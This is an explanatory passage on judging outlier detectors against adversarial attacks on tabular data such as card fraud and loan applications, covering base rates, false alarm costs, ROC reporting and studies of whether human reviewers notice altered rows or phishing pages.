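
Suppose a system receives a million inputs and one in 10,000 is an attack. The detector has an outlier rate of 90% on the attacks and a clean outlier rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 attacks and about 50,000 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in 560 is an attack.

If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, r the outlier rate and c the clean rate, then

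share of alarms that are real = πr / [πr + (1 − π)c]

When attacks are rare, this is roughly πr/c. Raising the outlier rate on attacks from 90% to 100% would add only ten real alarms. Lowering the rate on clean inputs to 1% while still catching 90 attacks would leave about 10,000 false alarms, or 111 for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the clean rate would have to be about 0.009%.

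The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. It is 15% if one input in 100 is an attack, and two-thirds if one in ten is. A detector that is useless for card payments might therefore work well on a website under constant automated attack.

The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. If an investigator spends 20 minutes on each one, 50,000 alarms would take almost 17,000 hours. If the system only asks the applicant for another document, a 5% false alarm rate might be acceptable.

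Investigators with limited time will look at the highest scores first, but the outlier rate depends only on how many rows exceed the 95% threshold, not by how far. Suppose the data has ten independent Gaussian features, and every row from attack A has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25, while half the rows from attack B score 10 and half score 50. The threshold is about 18.3, so A's outlier rate is 100% and B's is 50%, but investigators would look at B's high-scoring rows first.

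| Threshold | False alarms per million ordinary rows | Attack A flagged | Attack B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 (95%) | 50,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 23.2 (99%) | 10,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 35.6 (99.99%) | 100 | 0% | 50% |

At the usual threshold, attack A's outlier rate is twice attack B's. But about 5,300 ordinary rows in every million score above 25, which ranks them ahead of attack A's rows. Investigators who can check only the 100 highest-scoring rows would therefore find half of attack B's rows and none of attack A's.

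Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. For rare attacks, the false positive axis needs a logarithmic scale, because the part of the curve that matters may lie below 0.1%. Measuring that part requires many ordinary rows, because with only 1,000, the lowest measurable false positive rate above zero is 0.1%.

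Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. If a second detector catches 90% of the attacks, has a 1% false alarm rate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the million inputs yield 81 real alarms and about 500 false ones. Real detectors are unlikely to be so independent, because most of them will flag the same genuine but unusual customers. Flagging a row when either detector flags it increases false alarms. Two independent detectors with clean rates of 5% would together flag almost 10% of ordinary rows, so any comparison with a single detector should first match the pair's combined clean rate to that of the single detector.

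### Do reviewers see the altered rows at all?

Two studies of financial fraud disagree about whether attackers need to account for human reviewers. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, consider systems in which people inspect risky transactions and decide whether to block them. They call an attack imperceptible if it passes the fraud check without anyone noticing. They assume that this depends mainly on changes to the fields investigators usually check, so their distance measure gives those fields more weight.

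This made the attack alter up to 64% fewer of the most commonly checked fields. The attack fooled the researchers' own model on every fraudulent transaction they tried, and 13.6% of the attempts succeeded against a fraud detection system in actual use. An outlier rate wouldn't show that the attack altered fewer commonly checked fields, because an outlier detector doesn't distinguish fields that investigators always check from fields they never open.

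In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that imperceptibility shouldn't be part of a card fraudster's goal. Investigators see only the few transactions that the automatic system ranks as most suspicious, so getting past the system is enough. The fraudster also has no genuine transaction that the fraud must resemble. A fraudster with a stolen card can choose the amount but can't change the card's fixed details, and usually doesn't know the card's history, which the system also uses.

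The disagreement is mostly about how transactions reach a reviewer. If the model under attack selects which transactions are reviewed, a successful attack also keeps the transaction from the reviewer, however strange it looks. If reviewers also get random samples, or a separate outlier detector selects some transactions, a strange-looking one is more likely to be noticed. An outlier rate is therefore easier to interpret if the researcher says who or what would act on an outlier flag.

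In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) go further and call imperceptibility ill-defined for tables, and sometimes irrelevant. They would limit attacks mainly by what each change costs the attacker. They also point out that some successful attacks are worth more than others. Suppose a detector misses 90 frauds worth 10 euros each and catches ten worth 10,000 euros each. The outlier rate is only 10%, but the frauds it caught account for 99% of the money at stake.

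### Do people notice what detectors flag?

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether people would notice an attack with a low outlier rate. Simonetto and colleagues note that researchers had not tested any of the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement. Similarly, for counterfactual explanations, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reported no known user study confirming which distance measure matches people's sense of how far apart two rows are.

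The closest study since then is *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026). In it, 167 people each rated 12 of 85 altered records about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for plausibility, satisfaction and three other qualities. The researchers compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including the average distance to the five nearest training rows, which is essentially a nearest-neighbour outlier score.

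Across all 85 records, the correlation between that distance and the combined rating was between -0.1 and 0.1. The distance was related to some of the ratings for mushrooms, but not for heart disease. The only measure with a significant overall correlation (0.31) compares a row's distance from its predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. This fits Itzhakev and colleagues' finding that comparing rows with their predicted class usually catches more adversarial examples.

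The study doesn't prove that outlier scores are irrelevant to reviewers. With 85 records, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. All the records came from a method that already pulls altered rows towards the data, so there may have been few real outliers among them. The participants also saw the original record next to the altered one, with the changes highlighted, and they judged the quality of an explanation, whereas a loan officer would judge whether an application is genuine.

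In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether people become suspicious of adversarial examples, though with web pages instead of tables. In one study, 235 people tried to tell legitimate pages from ordinary phishing pages. In another, 235 other people tried to tell legitimate pages from phishing pages that had evaded an automatic detector. Yuan and colleagues had made some of the evasive pages, using four kinds of alteration, and real attackers had made the rest.

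| Phishing page | Share recognised as phishing | Coded comments that mention the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | – |
| Added typos | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Added images in the footer | 50–56% | 8 of 61 |
| Password made visible | 50–56% | 11 of 137 |
| Added background image | 50–56% | 3 of 89 |
| Made by real attackers | 63% | – |

People overlooked a new background but noticed a few misspelt words, even though the background changes far more of the page. Content that looked wrong made them suspicious, and the size of the change mattered much less. If people reviewing tables behave the same way, a 44-year-old in the "over 45" group might alarm them more than an unusually large loan, even though the Mahalanobis distance could be larger for the loan.

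People raise false alarms too. In the second study, participants mistook 12% of the legitimate pages for phishing, so even 85% recognition wouldn't solve the problem of rare attacks. Yuan and colleagues also told the participants to look for phishing, which probably made them more alert than in everyday life.

A better test for tables could borrow from research on text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes showing judges a shuffled mix of real and adversarial inputs and asking them which ones a computer has altered. An adversarial input counts as unsuspicious if less than a set share of the judges pick it out.

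For tables, the mix should include both altered and unaltered rows, with some of each that the outlier detector flags and some that it doesn't. If judges pick out flagged altered rows more often than unflagged ones, the outlier rate predicts suspicion to some extent. If they suspect flagged unaltered rows as often as flagged altered ones, they are reacting to rarity and can't tell an attack from an unusual customer. The judges should be loan officers or fraud investigators, and they should see the finished rows without the originals, as they would at work.
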